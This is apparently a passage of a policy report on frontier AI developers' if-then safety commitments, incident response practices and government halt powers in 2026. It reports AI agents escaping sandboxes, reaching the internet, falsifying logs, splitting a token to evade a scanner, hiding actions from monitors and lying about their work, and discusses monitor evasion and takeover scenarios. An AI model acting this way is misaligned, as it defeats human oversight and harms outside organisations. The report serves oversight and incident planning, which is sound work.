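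Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the general pledge with promises that depend on competitors. The company will delay development and deployment if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that nobody else soon will. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has "a significant lead". It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk and its own precautions are worse than theirs.

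These two promises leave out many likely situations. Neither applies if Anthropic has two close rivals and one of them is careless, or if Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, which it concedes will often be the case. The bar for a "highly capable" model is also high. In version 3.0, the term meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into a single year.

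Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. First, the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and developers have more powerful models by the time such trials finish. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, one company may be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

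These reasons rest on the argument that if a careful developer pauses and the others do not, the least careful ones will set the pace and the careful one will lose its influence. Anthropic admits that this had not yet happened, but says it was likely enough to prepare for.

According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke a promise when it dropped its pledge to pause, and some conclude that AI companies' safety commitments are worthless. In Anthropic's defence, it announced the change openly, before reaching the levels it thought it could not handle, when it could have quietly defined the later safeguards so loosely that it would easily comply. But a pledge to pause has value only when pausing is difficult. Anthropic dropped its pledge when keeping it began to look difficult, so outsiders have good reason to put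 less trust in the next one.

### What followed when Astra reached Critical

OpenAI made a firmer promise. If a model reached Critical, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on them given only a general goal.

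On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for its upcoming model, Astra. By 1 September, OpenAI was sure that Astra had reached it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. It had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary account into one with full control. OpenAI released Astra two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026) and at first limited access for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

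| Framework, April 2025 | OpenAI's actions, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Halt development at Critical until the company has specified adequate safeguards | Paused the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls; other work continued |
| Update the framework before any model reaches Critical (an expectation, not a promise) | Announced a revision on 18 August; classified Astra under the existing definition on 1 September |
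| Release only if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | Concluded that they did, and released the model with restrictions |

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how literally one reads it. The framework required the company to have specified safeguards before continuing, which can be done much faster than showing that they work. OpenAI announced stricter controls on the same day as its suspicion, so it can argue that it soon met this condition. But someone who read "halt further development" in 2025 would probably have expected all work on the model to stop.

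The trigger still had some effect. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, tightened security, monitored all of the model's tool use and published evidence for its decision. In a test of attempts to trick the model, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure. Without its usual safeguards, Sol took that chance in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

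These are real improvements, but they don't settle whether the risk was low enough. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the forbidden requests, though OpenAI's other filters may catch many of them. A model that recognised the temptation as a test would also have scored zero. OpenAI also relies partly on monitoring Astra's written reasoning, which it had said was becoming harder to do. An outside body might have approved the release on the same evidence, but the framework left the decision to OpenAI.

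OpenAI had also changed its rules since 2023. Its first framework allowed it to release only models whose risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. OpenAI dropped that limit in April 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported. Nobody can say whether Astra would have met the old limit, because OpenAI would have scored the remaining risk itself.

### Why companies break or weaken commitments

Vague wording is one reason if-then commitments are not kept. When GPT-5.3-Codex became OpenAI's first model to reach High in cybersecurity, in February 2026, safety experts said the company had not added the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only when a model could also operate independently for long periods, according to Fortune (2026). The framework supports both readings, because it mentions long-range autonomy when describing the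 risk but does not make it a condition in the list of required safeguards. In July, OpenAI's agents reportedly worked on their own for days before and during the Hugging Face attack, which Fortune says would seem to meet the condition even as OpenAI reads it.

The company could also choose the reading that required less of it. Anthropic's leaders likewise make the final decision on whether their own risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but this checks only whether the company followed its procedures, such as writing a risk report, and not whether the report's conclusion was right. The policy does require a fuller external review if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information.

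Companies can be candid about lapses. In 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished one set of tests three days late and had run some of them without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. But small lapses like these are easy to admit. In February 2026, the company said that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already responded well to this problem when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, by promising sabotage risk reports for all future frontier models clearly more capable than that one, whether or not they crossed the threshold. Commitments like this are easier to keep because they don't depend on a disputed judgement.

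The cost of keeping a promise also rises before the trigger is met. Suppose a company with yearly revenue of $4 billion promises to pause any model that evades a monitor, and to pay $50 million if it breaks the promise. A month's pause would cost $20 million, so keeping the promise is cheaper. Two years later, revenue is $48 billion, the model does much of the company's engineering, and the same pause would cost $400 million. The company would then save $350 million by breaking its promise. If it had promised to pay 15% of a month's revenue instead, the payment would have grown from $50 million to $600 million, and keeping the promise would still be cheaper.

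Rivals give companies another reason to back out of their commitments. Karnofsky accepted this and suggested that early commitments include an escape clause for cases where a less careful company is close to building a more capable model. Such clauses differ in what they require when a company doesn't know what its rivals are doing. OpenAI must keep its safeguards in that case, because it may relax them only after rigorously confirming that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable protection. Anthropic does not have to delay, because its duty to do so applies only once it has clear evidence about its rivals.

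The argument that rivals make a pause pointless is also much weaker for misbehaviour than for capability. If several companies are about to build models that could help terrorists, one company's pause may achieve little. But OpenAI's agents could not have attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI kept its tests stopped, whatever Google or Anthropic were doing. A commitment to stop a misbehaving model therefore doesn't need an escape clause for competition.

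Finally, companies can rewrite their promises. Anthropic revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, and five of those revisions came in 2026. Some made it stricter, such as the change in April 2026 that let the oversight trust demand an external review. Others loosened it. In October 2024, Anthropic turned its trigger for autonomous replication into a "checkpoint" that leads only to more testing and faster preparation. In May 2025, the month it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic had reasons for each change, but when a company changes a rule just as the rule is about to apply, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is fixing the rule or avoiding it.

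### Whether catching a model would be enough

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, raised a deeper doubt in a 2024 essay, *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* He was not confident that a developer would withdraw a very capable model after catching it trying to escape. Staff who already feared misalignment would regard the attempt as proof, but their colleagues could call it a quirk, and a single case would give researchers little to study. By then the model would also be extremely valuable, and competitors would be close behind.

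The events of 2026 partly support him. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders let the test continue despite what they had found. After the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol remained in use, and the outside investigators relied on it in August. OpenAI argues in its defence that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack.

OpenAI did pause some of its training after the attack on Hugging Face, and it reportedly shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because of how the model behaved in tests. But Hugging Face had already made the attack public, whereas Shlegeris was worried about an attempt that only the developer knows about. OpenAI did not stop after the alert of 27 June, which is closer to that situation than the attack is.

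A written commitment can work even when sceptical staff remain unconvinced that a model is dangerous, if the company has agreed to stop whenever a model tampers with a monitor, whatever anyone thinks the model intended.

### The case for flexibility

Companies can reply that they set the early thresholds when they knew little and should be able to correct their mistakes. This is partly right. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months, which the company says led staff to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. The policy's trigger for autonomous replication was a placeholder while the company learned more about the threat. Karnofsky warned in the Carnegie Endowment paper that many tests and safeguards might look ill-conceived within a year or two.

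*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the opposite argument. A commitment written in 2020 might have required a pause once an AI system appeared to deceive or pretended to be aligned. Models have since done, or nearly done, the behaviors the post lists. The post concludes that developers should pause as if they had made that commitment.

The exercise is a useful check on the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA. But the imagined rule is a bad trigger, because "what looks like deception" would cover a model that lies in a role-play as well as one that hides an attack on a real company. A developer that had signed it would have had to choose between stopping over trivial cases and ignoring its own rule.

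A better compromise is to restrict when changes take effect. A company could tighten a trigger at once, but a looser version would apply only to models whose training starts after the company has published the change and its reasons. This would let the company correct a badly chosen threshold without exempting the model that is about to cross it. If the company discovers halfway through training that a rule is absurd, it could still override the rule openly, provided the commitment includes a way to do so.

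### A weak commitment rewritten

Suppose a developer publishes this promise: "If we find evidence of serious deceptive behaviour, we will take appropriate measures, which may include pausing deployment." The developer could break it only by doing nothing. The table shows how to rewrite it so that outsiders can check whether the developer has kept it.

| Part | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
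| Trigger | "Evidence of serious deceptive behaviour" | In training, testing or internal use, an agent disables a monitor or changes a log entry, and a record it can't reach confirms this |
| Default action | "Appropriate measures, which may include pausing" | Stop every agent that runs the model and can execute code; do not release the model or widen its access |
| Deadline | None | Stop within one hour; remain stopped until investigators have explained the cause in writing |
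| Decision-maker | "We" | The head of security or a deputy, both named, orders the stop; only the board's safety committee can override it |
| Outside party | None | A government testing body, such as the UK AI Security Institute, receives notice within 24 hours and the written explanation later |
| Cost of overriding | None | The chief executive publishes the override and the reasons within 48 hours; the company pays 15% of a month's revenue for each month it lasts |

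The trigger leaves out motive because staff could argue for weeks about whether an agent meant to deceive anyone. It also leaves out missing log entries because a technical fault may cause them.

Tests designed to provoke tampering need an exception, since staff would otherwise have a reason not to run them. But the company should register each of these tests with the outside party beforehand, so that it can't later relabel an embarrassing event as a planned test.

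The board has to be able to override the commitment, because stopping the model could do harm. For example, the model might be running the company's own security systems, so that stopping it would expose customers to attack. The payment makes an override expensive enough that the board will use it only for a good reason. The money should go to a fund the company does not control, perhaps one for outside safety research.

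Few companies would volunteer to pay such a penalty, but a government or a large customer could require it in a contract. Publishing the override would have some deterrent effect even without a payment. Anthropic drew critical headlines when it weakened its pledge, and a company that overrides a specific promise about a specific model could expect harsher criticism.

This commitment would have applied in July to the agents that falsified records, if OpenAI was comparing its logs with protected copies. It would not have applied in May, when agents used an improvised message board and reached the internet but are not known to have altered any logs. A company would need a separate commitment for unsanctioned network access. Several narrow commitments are better than one broad one that staff have to interpret under pressure.

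### Exchanging plans before an incident

A commitment can still fail if only its author has read it, because other organisations won't know what to expect. Mengesha proposes that organisations tell each other in advance which signs they would act on, what they would do and what they would need from one another. They could then find gaps and conflicts between their plans before an incident happens.

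OpenAI reported the Australian Medicare breach to a public inbox. If OpenAI and the agency had compared plans beforehand, OpenAI could have learned whom to call, and the agency could have asked for early findings instead of a finished investigation.

Exchanging plans could also make rivals more willing to pause. Suppose pausing would cost either of two developers $1 billion. If both pause, each avoids $1.5 billion in expected losses, but if only one pauses, each avoids just $200 million. A developer that pauses alone is therefore $800 million worse off. If both pause, each gains $500 million, which is more than the $200 million a developer would gain by carrying on while its rival paused. Each would pause if it were confident that the other would, and a credible plan from its rival could give it that confidence.

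Exchanging plans no longer works if a company can win enough customers by carrying on. If it could gain $1 billion of extra business while its rival paused, carrying on would be worth $1.2 billion and pausing only $500 million. The companies would then also need a penalty or a regulator to hold them to their promises.

Companies also need to tell rivals and governments what the trigger and the response are, but they don't need to explain exactly how their monitors work. They should keep those details out of public documents that may end up in training data, because a model trained on them could learn which records to avoid in order to escape detection.

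## Stopping, containing and restarting AI systems after an incident

An if-then commitment can oblige a developer to stop its agents. Staff then need to know how to stop them, what to save, whom to tell and when to restart them. Three US agencies, NIST, the NSA and CISA, published the main official guide, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, on 16 October 2026. It lists ten voluntary practices.

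An executive order directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "AI", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. In this document, the phrase covers the AI agents companies run today and does not imply that they are smarter than people.

The agencies define a control incident as one in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that breach explicit or implicit limits the operator set to define the task or ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to act. A near miss must carry "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming a control incident.

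An agent can cause a control incident without hacking anything, for example by making unauthorised payments or moving machinery without permission. The incident doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company. The NSA (2026) press release is narrower on this point, describing control incidents as actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent. Developers should use the full definition, because OpenAI's agents broke their limits inside the company weeks before they attacked anyone else.

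### From the first alert to the restart

A response has seven steps. The middle column of the table draws mainly on the federal practices, and the last column suggests how staff can tell they have finished.

| Step | What staff do | Finished when |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Check the alert against a record the agent did not write | They know the alert is real or false, or the time limit has passed |
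| Contain | Shut down the affected agent, pause similar ones, cancel the credentials they used | Independent records show no further activity |
| Preserve evidence | Copy the model, its environment and the logs | The copies are out of the agents' reach |
| Notify | Tell affected outsiders and the authorities | A person at each organisation has replied |
| Find the cause | Reconstruct events; look for the same failure in similar agents | They can explain why the agent tried, as well as how it succeeded |
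| Fix | Rebuild from trusted copies; close hidden routes back in | The new controls stop a replay of the incident |
| Restart | Test monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown controls | Senior leaders have accepted the remaining risk in writing |

These steps overlap. If confirmation takes too long, staff should contain the agent anyway, and they have to start saving evidence during containment. Under the practices, developers should also agree on severity scores beforehand, so that responders know how drastic to be. But the practices leave the details of scoring to future work, so each company has to write its own scale, such as the four-level one proposed earlier.

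Incidents during training need extra repairs. National Law Review explains that recovery should not reinforce the behaviour that caused the incident or make later misconduct harder to detect. A developer might go back to a version of the model from before training rewarded the misconduct, but it would also have to check what else the misaligned version had affected. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI wants to be able to trace every use of a misaligned model, such as writing training data or grading other models. Without those records, the company could delete the model and still train its successor on data the model wrote.

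### Who may stop an agent

Under the practices, developers should decide in advance how to respond to particular scenarios and automate those responses. A program could then end a run as soon as an agent contacts a forbidden address, without waiting for a person to intervene.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, compares such "circuit-breakers" to automatic trading halts and emergency shutdowns at nuclear plants. He recommends them for accidental loss of control, where breaking the connection between systems ends the problem. An AI system that deliberately resists control is an intelligent opponent that adapts, so for that case he recommends a planned series of increasingly severe measures, each requiring authorisation.

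Gruetzemacher writes about catastrophes, and an on-call engineer usually can't tell an accident from deliberate resistance when an alert arrives. But a company can still make the least disruptive stops automatic and reserve the most disruptive ones for named people. Anyone on duty should be able to end an internal test without asking, since staff can run it again. Withdrawing a model that hospitals or power companies use could hurt people, so a senior person should make that decision by a set deadline, with a deputy as backup. Restarting a system should always require more authority than stopping it.

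### One agent or all of them

Stopping only the caught agent interrupts the least work but can leave other misbehaving agents running. If a monitor catches half of all misbehaving agents, there is on average one uncaught agent for each caught one. Agents that run the same model on the same tasks are likely to find the same way out, and they may have left each other instructions. The practices therefore recommend shutting down the affected runs automatically, pausing similar agents and investigating whether they were involved.

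According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a NIST workshop warned that disconnecting a single machine may not be enough to isolate even one agent if it can use several tools and connected services. Staff also have to revoke the credentials the agent could still use elsewhere.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. This rule covered agents that nobody had caught, but let harmless work continue. Staff could also apply it quickly, because they only had to know what each agent could do, not what it intended.

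### Stopping without destroying the evidence

Switching off a machine erases its memory, and rebuilding a service can erase the remaining evidence. OpenAI lost its agents' first message board this way in July. It is safer to disconnect the machine from the network, freeze it, copy its contents and then shut it down. If it can't be frozen within a minute or two, staff should switch it off anyway, because losing evidence usually does less harm than letting an attack continue.

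According to National Law Review, developers should save the model's weights, intermediate versions from training, the test environment and the network logs. They should also keep the requests that a safeguard rejected, which show what the agent tried to do. Rerunning the test is a poor substitute for these records because the agent may behave differently.

Under these practices, people should also verify the key facts, and models from another family should check the analysis. The outside investigators at OpenAI did not follow the second recommendation when they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack.

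National Law Review suggests that, where appropriate, companies put incident investigations under a lawyer's direction to preserve legal privilege, which can keep findings out of court. This is sensible for the company but could delay information that victims need. A developer can avoid some of this conflict by sending victims the raw logs that concern them before anyone writes an analysis.

### When the monitoring fails

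An agent that misbehaves while its monitor is down triggers no alert. The voluntary incident practices from NIST, NSA and CISA therefore call for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

If a monitor works 99.9% of the time, stopping agents during every outage halts them for only about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, plus the time it takes to restart. That is a small loss for dangerous tests. A company could allow a grace period of a minute or two so that trivial faults do not stop the agents.

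Tampering is harder to handle because the monitor may seem to be working. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that agents could have used one flaw in OpenAI's internal system to hide hundreds of actions from its monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The shutdown rule should therefore also apply when two records do not match, for example when the network log contains more connections than the monitor reviewed.

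### Outsiders whom agents harm

In TechRadar, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga criticises the federal practices for leaving out the victims. The co-founder writes that four developers disclosed roughly 30 incidents between July and October and that about half reached an outside party. None of the victims was training or testing an agent at the time, but the practices mainly address organisations that do this.

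The text recommends that developers create a channel for reports from affected third parties. Developers should also notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including those that were not its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with the responders of those affected.

The critic is right on the narrower point that the practices cover how developers can help victims but not what victims can do themselves. He recommends that companies keep their own logs for longer, cancel any access an agent obtained and search for accounts or software it left behind. The practices are also voluntary, so a victim can't count on hearing from the developer by any particular date.

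He notes that under the practices, a developer should revoke the credentials it controls, but an agent may have stolen a password that belongs to someone else. Only the owner can cancel that password, and only after learning about the theft. Developers should therefore notify the owner as part of containment, before they know the cause. They can write "Our agent obtained this token at 14:10; please cancel it" without an investigation. Many organisations may need such notices, since by 23 October OpenAI had informed more than 100 about unauthorised activity by its agents.

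### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026

| What stopped | Dates | Duration | Basis for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: employees' use of a model built for long tasks | Ended several weeks before 20 July | Not disclosed | New tests based on the failures; monitors that caught more misconduct in replays |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Announced 18 August | Two weeks; the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring, smaller runs first |
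| OpenAI: training, testing and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days | Attempts by its own agents to escape; repairs; no internet access |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported 28 September | Cancelled | None; OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base |
| Anthropic: external cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Announced 31 August | Several weeks for the training environments | Evaluators must check that a test is sealed |

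The first pause had a good restart test but too narrow a scope. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was told to post its results only on the messaging service Slack. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its test environment, then posted the results publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. In another task, it split a login token in two so that a security scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI paused access, built a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions, and replayed a small set of earlier cases. The monitor caught considerably more misconduct than before, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be minor.

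A replay like this is one of the better restart tests because it checks the fix against the actual failure. It is still limited, since the agents did not always repeat their misconduct and the designers knew what they were looking for. More importantly, the pause covered only employees' use of the model. OpenAI still ran its hacking tests in July without reasoning monitors, although it had already learned that a persistent model will look for ways out.

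In August, OpenAI restarted its work in stages. It reviewed each type of research separately, moved safety research to the new environments first, and used small training runs to gather evidence before the largest one. OpenAI says the work came at great cost and estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work being monitored. Experts estimated that the computing for the investigation cost $4 million to $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). If that is about right, finding the cause costs little compared with building frontier models, and a company has little financial excuse for skipping it.

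The August repairs held for only about a month. A research model then used a configuration error to get limited internet access and query a public chatbot, which led to the September pause. OpenAI ended the pause on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, so outsiders could not examine the decision for three weeks.

OpenAI's evidence for restarting training came from teams of agents that it had instructed to break out of their test environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and OpenAI then repaired the flaws they had used. OpenAI said it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors detecting it. That does not rule out routes that take more effort, and a persistent model may make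 that effort.

This is useful evidence about containment, and much better than fixing a single flaw and carrying on. But it does not show that the models have become less inclined to escape, and the evidence comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood's own review found weaknesses, but they had not verified OpenAI's fixes. Outsiders can understand one of OpenAI's changes without trusting its tests. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, says that frontier training should have no live internet access.

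OpenAI made a separate decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI deserves credit for acting on test results before any public harm, but GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so the company still had a new product to sell. Cancelling a release would be harder if a rival had just overtaken it.

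In December, OpenAI complained that pausing had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it had paused without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, but it told TechCrunch that the delay was unrelated to any safety incident, so the delay is not evidence that Anthropic acts on warning shots.

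### Safety cases and who should judge them

Under the federal practices, a developer may resume when its senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, but the practices do not specify what should satisfy them. A safety case is one possible basis for that decision. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to developing a model as well as deploying it.

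For a restart, the main claim might be that a training run will not harm anyone outside the company. Two claims could support it: agents can't reach the internet, and a monitor will stop any agent that does. Each would need evidence, such as results from deliberate escape attempts and planted alarms. Writing the argument down also makes it easier to see whether both claims could fail for the same reason. Suppose agents escape in 1% of runs and the monitor misses 10% of escapes. If these failures are independent, one run in 1,000 ends in an undetected escape. If the flaw that lets an agent out also hides it from the monitor, as many as ten in 1,000 could.

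On 28 September, during its pause, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star". It concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because models behave in new ways at each level of ability. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines did not cover deployment. By November, however, OpenAI was also requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and again before it was released to the public.

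In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜 describes how OpenAI wants to review the documents. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent, and the training team has to respond. The head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist each have a veto. If a new flaw undermines the argument, a plan for pausing all affected runs takes effect. The leaders responsible for a run also answer for its safety in their performance reviews.

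The dissent is probably the most useful part, because a team that wants to restart will find it hard to notice what it has overlooked. The vetoes would stop a run if only one leader was worried, but they would help less if all the leaders felt the same commercial pressure. thezvi wants more people to have vetoes, including the board and technical staff. He also wants attempts that a safeguard blocks, or that the model abandons, to count as misalignment incidents. The federal definition of a near miss would already cover many of these attempts.

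After a serious incident, an outside body should also judge the safety case. METR or the UK AI Security Institute could do this, provided it can run the model, read the logs and publish its conclusion without the company's approval. The company might still make the final decision, but it would have to explain any disagreement publicly. To keep the delay short, the outside body could first ask whether the new controls would have stopped the incident and whether anyone knows why the agent attempted it. The evidence OpenAI published in October is mostly relevant to the first question.

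### A drill with a clock

The *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) from In-Q-Tel, a firm that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, says that few organisations are ready for AI failures and recommends drills. In a tabletop drill, staff work through an invented incident together. The organisers should time each step from the moment the responsible person has the information needed to act.

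In this example, a planted log entry appears at 02:00 on a Saturday. It shows that an agent in a hacking test has logged into an outside company's server, which is a Level 4 event on the scale proposed earlier. The engineers freeze a batch of harmless agents so that this step takes a realistic amount of time, and a colleague plays the affected company.

| Step | Target (minutes) | Drill (minutes) | Finished at |
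|---|---|---|---|
| The alert reaches the on-call engineer | 5 | 4 | 02:04 |
| The engineer confirms it from the network log | 15 | 15 | 02:19 |
| The incident lead rates it Level 4 | 10 | 12 | 02:31 |
| Someone with authority orders the stop | 10 | 105 | 04:16 |
| Engineers freeze the agents and copy the evidence | 15 | 11 | 04:27 |
| Staff telephone the affected company | 60 | 45 | 05:12 |
| Total | 115 | 192 | |

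Containment took 147 minutes instead of 55. The engineers beat their target, and nearly all the extra time came from the decision. The chief executive did not answer, reaching the deputy took 25 minutes, and the deputy then spent 80 minutes asking about customers and legal risk. If the organisers recorded only when the agents stopped, they would not see the cause of the delay and might buy the engineers better tools.

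A default rule would fix this. If nobody with authority decided within 10 minutes, the incident lead would order the stop, and the agents would be frozen at 02:52, 95 minutes sooner. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets in about five and a half hours. At that average rate, agents could read about 270 in 95 minutes.

The drill should also cover the decision to restart. Two days later in the scenario, a manager reports that engineers have patched the server flaw and asks to resume the test. The organisers have disconnected one monitor without telling staff. Staff pass if they find the disconnected monitor, replay the incident and ask why the agent targeted an outside company at all. They fail if they agree to restart because of the patch alone, as OpenAI did on 7 July, when the hacking tests resumed and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

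## Government plans and powers for an AI emergency

A developer is usually best placed to stop its own agents. Governments matter when the developer can't stop them, refuses to, or doesn't own the machines they have reached. OpenAI could end the July attack by itself only because its agents had not copied themselves to other companies' computers.

Suppose a developer tells a ministry that its AI agents have escaped and are running on rented machines in four countries. Officials first have to judge whether the report is right and how serious it is, which takes people who can read the agents' logs and preferably run the model. Someone then has to take charge, but it may be unclear who, because cyberattacks and faulty products normally belong to different departments and escaped agents may look like both. Whoever leads needs the power to order a halt, or enough influence that companies will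 agree to one, and the halt has to cover the cloud companies as well as the developer. Other staff have to tell hospitals, banks and power companies what to block. Officials also have to warn the other three countries quickly, before those countries find the agents and mistake them for an attack.

Few governments seem ready for an AI emergency. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international body based in China, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Emergency response and cross-border exercises were also among the clearest gaps. Some governments may have secret plans that this method can't detect, but those plans would be little help to cloud companies that don't know about them.

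### Two plans for a loss of control

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found that nobody had set clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it. They recommend that developers write and practise escalation protocols, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. They also recommend that governments consider mandatory reporting, protect whistleblowers, track computing resources and help secure model weights against theft.

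Most of this assumes that a developer, tester or whistleblower will notice the danger while there is still time to respond. Somani and colleagues acknowledge that a model may behave differently in tests than in use, and that containment may not work if a system has gained control of significant resources before anyone detects it. Models that anyone can download may also have no developer monitoring them who could alert the government.

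Gruetzemacher starts where that plan ends, with an AI system already outside anyone's control, and leaves detection and verification aside. He first asks whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, because a response plan is useful only if control can be regained.

The response has two stages. Containment cuts the system off from what it needs to keep running, such as data centres, networks and electricity. He sorts the measures into three classes by how much of this infrastructure they disrupt:

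- Class 0 measures affect at most a single facility.
- Class 1 measures restrict critical infrastructure, for example by shutting down cloud regions or parts of a network.
- Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure widely, including power, and could harm billions of people by disrupting food, water and medical supplies.

The July attack would have needed only Class 0 measures.

In the second stage, neutralisation, responders remove the threat before anyone lifts the containment. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that hides pieces of itself on household devices, along with a program that reads the news and restarts the system when restrictions ease. That scenario is speculative, but removing the threat first is a sound rule. OpenAI broke it on 7 July when it resumed its tests with the same models and tasks.

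He also wants governments to invest in resilience. Some measures would make a takeover harder, such as physical switches that let people shut down power stations quickly. Others, such as secure supplies of food and medicine, would make a shutdown easier to survive, so leaders would be more willing to order one. These investments do not depend on a warning sign, so they make sense even if the silent-onset view is right. Many would also help in a storm or a war.

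The containment plan depends on a more doubtful assumption, that authorities can reach the machines the AI system runs on. Gruetzemacher concedes that a sophisticated system might have spread to consumer devices that Class 1 measures would miss. Somani and colleagues' recommendations fit the incidents of 2026 better, and governments could carry out most of them without deciding whether a worse incident is plausible.

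### Who can order a halt

The European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, it can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. It can then request, without first getting a judge's permission, that the provider reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores such a request risks the fines described earlier.

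The power suits a problem that unfolds over weeks, because the Commission can require measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, and it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before requesting anything. The Commission can take a model off the European market, but that would not by itself stop a training run in California, and the Act may not cover unreleased models.

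No current US federal law was written to let officials halt a dangerous AI model. The president might try to stretch an older emergency law to cover AI, but lawyers would then be arguing about his authority while the model was still running. Proposals in Congress would fill this gap in different ways.

| Measure | Status | Who could halt a model | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; Commission's powers since 2 August 2026 | European Commission | Necessary and appropriate; for risk-reduction measures, an evaluation that raises serious concern |
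| AI Kill Switch Act | In committee on 26 November 2026 | Department of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials | An incident outside structured testing |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026; sponsors still revising it in November | Secretary of commerce | "Imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Anthropic's draft | Private draft on 5 November 2026 | Federal judge in Washington, if Commerce asks | Foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries |

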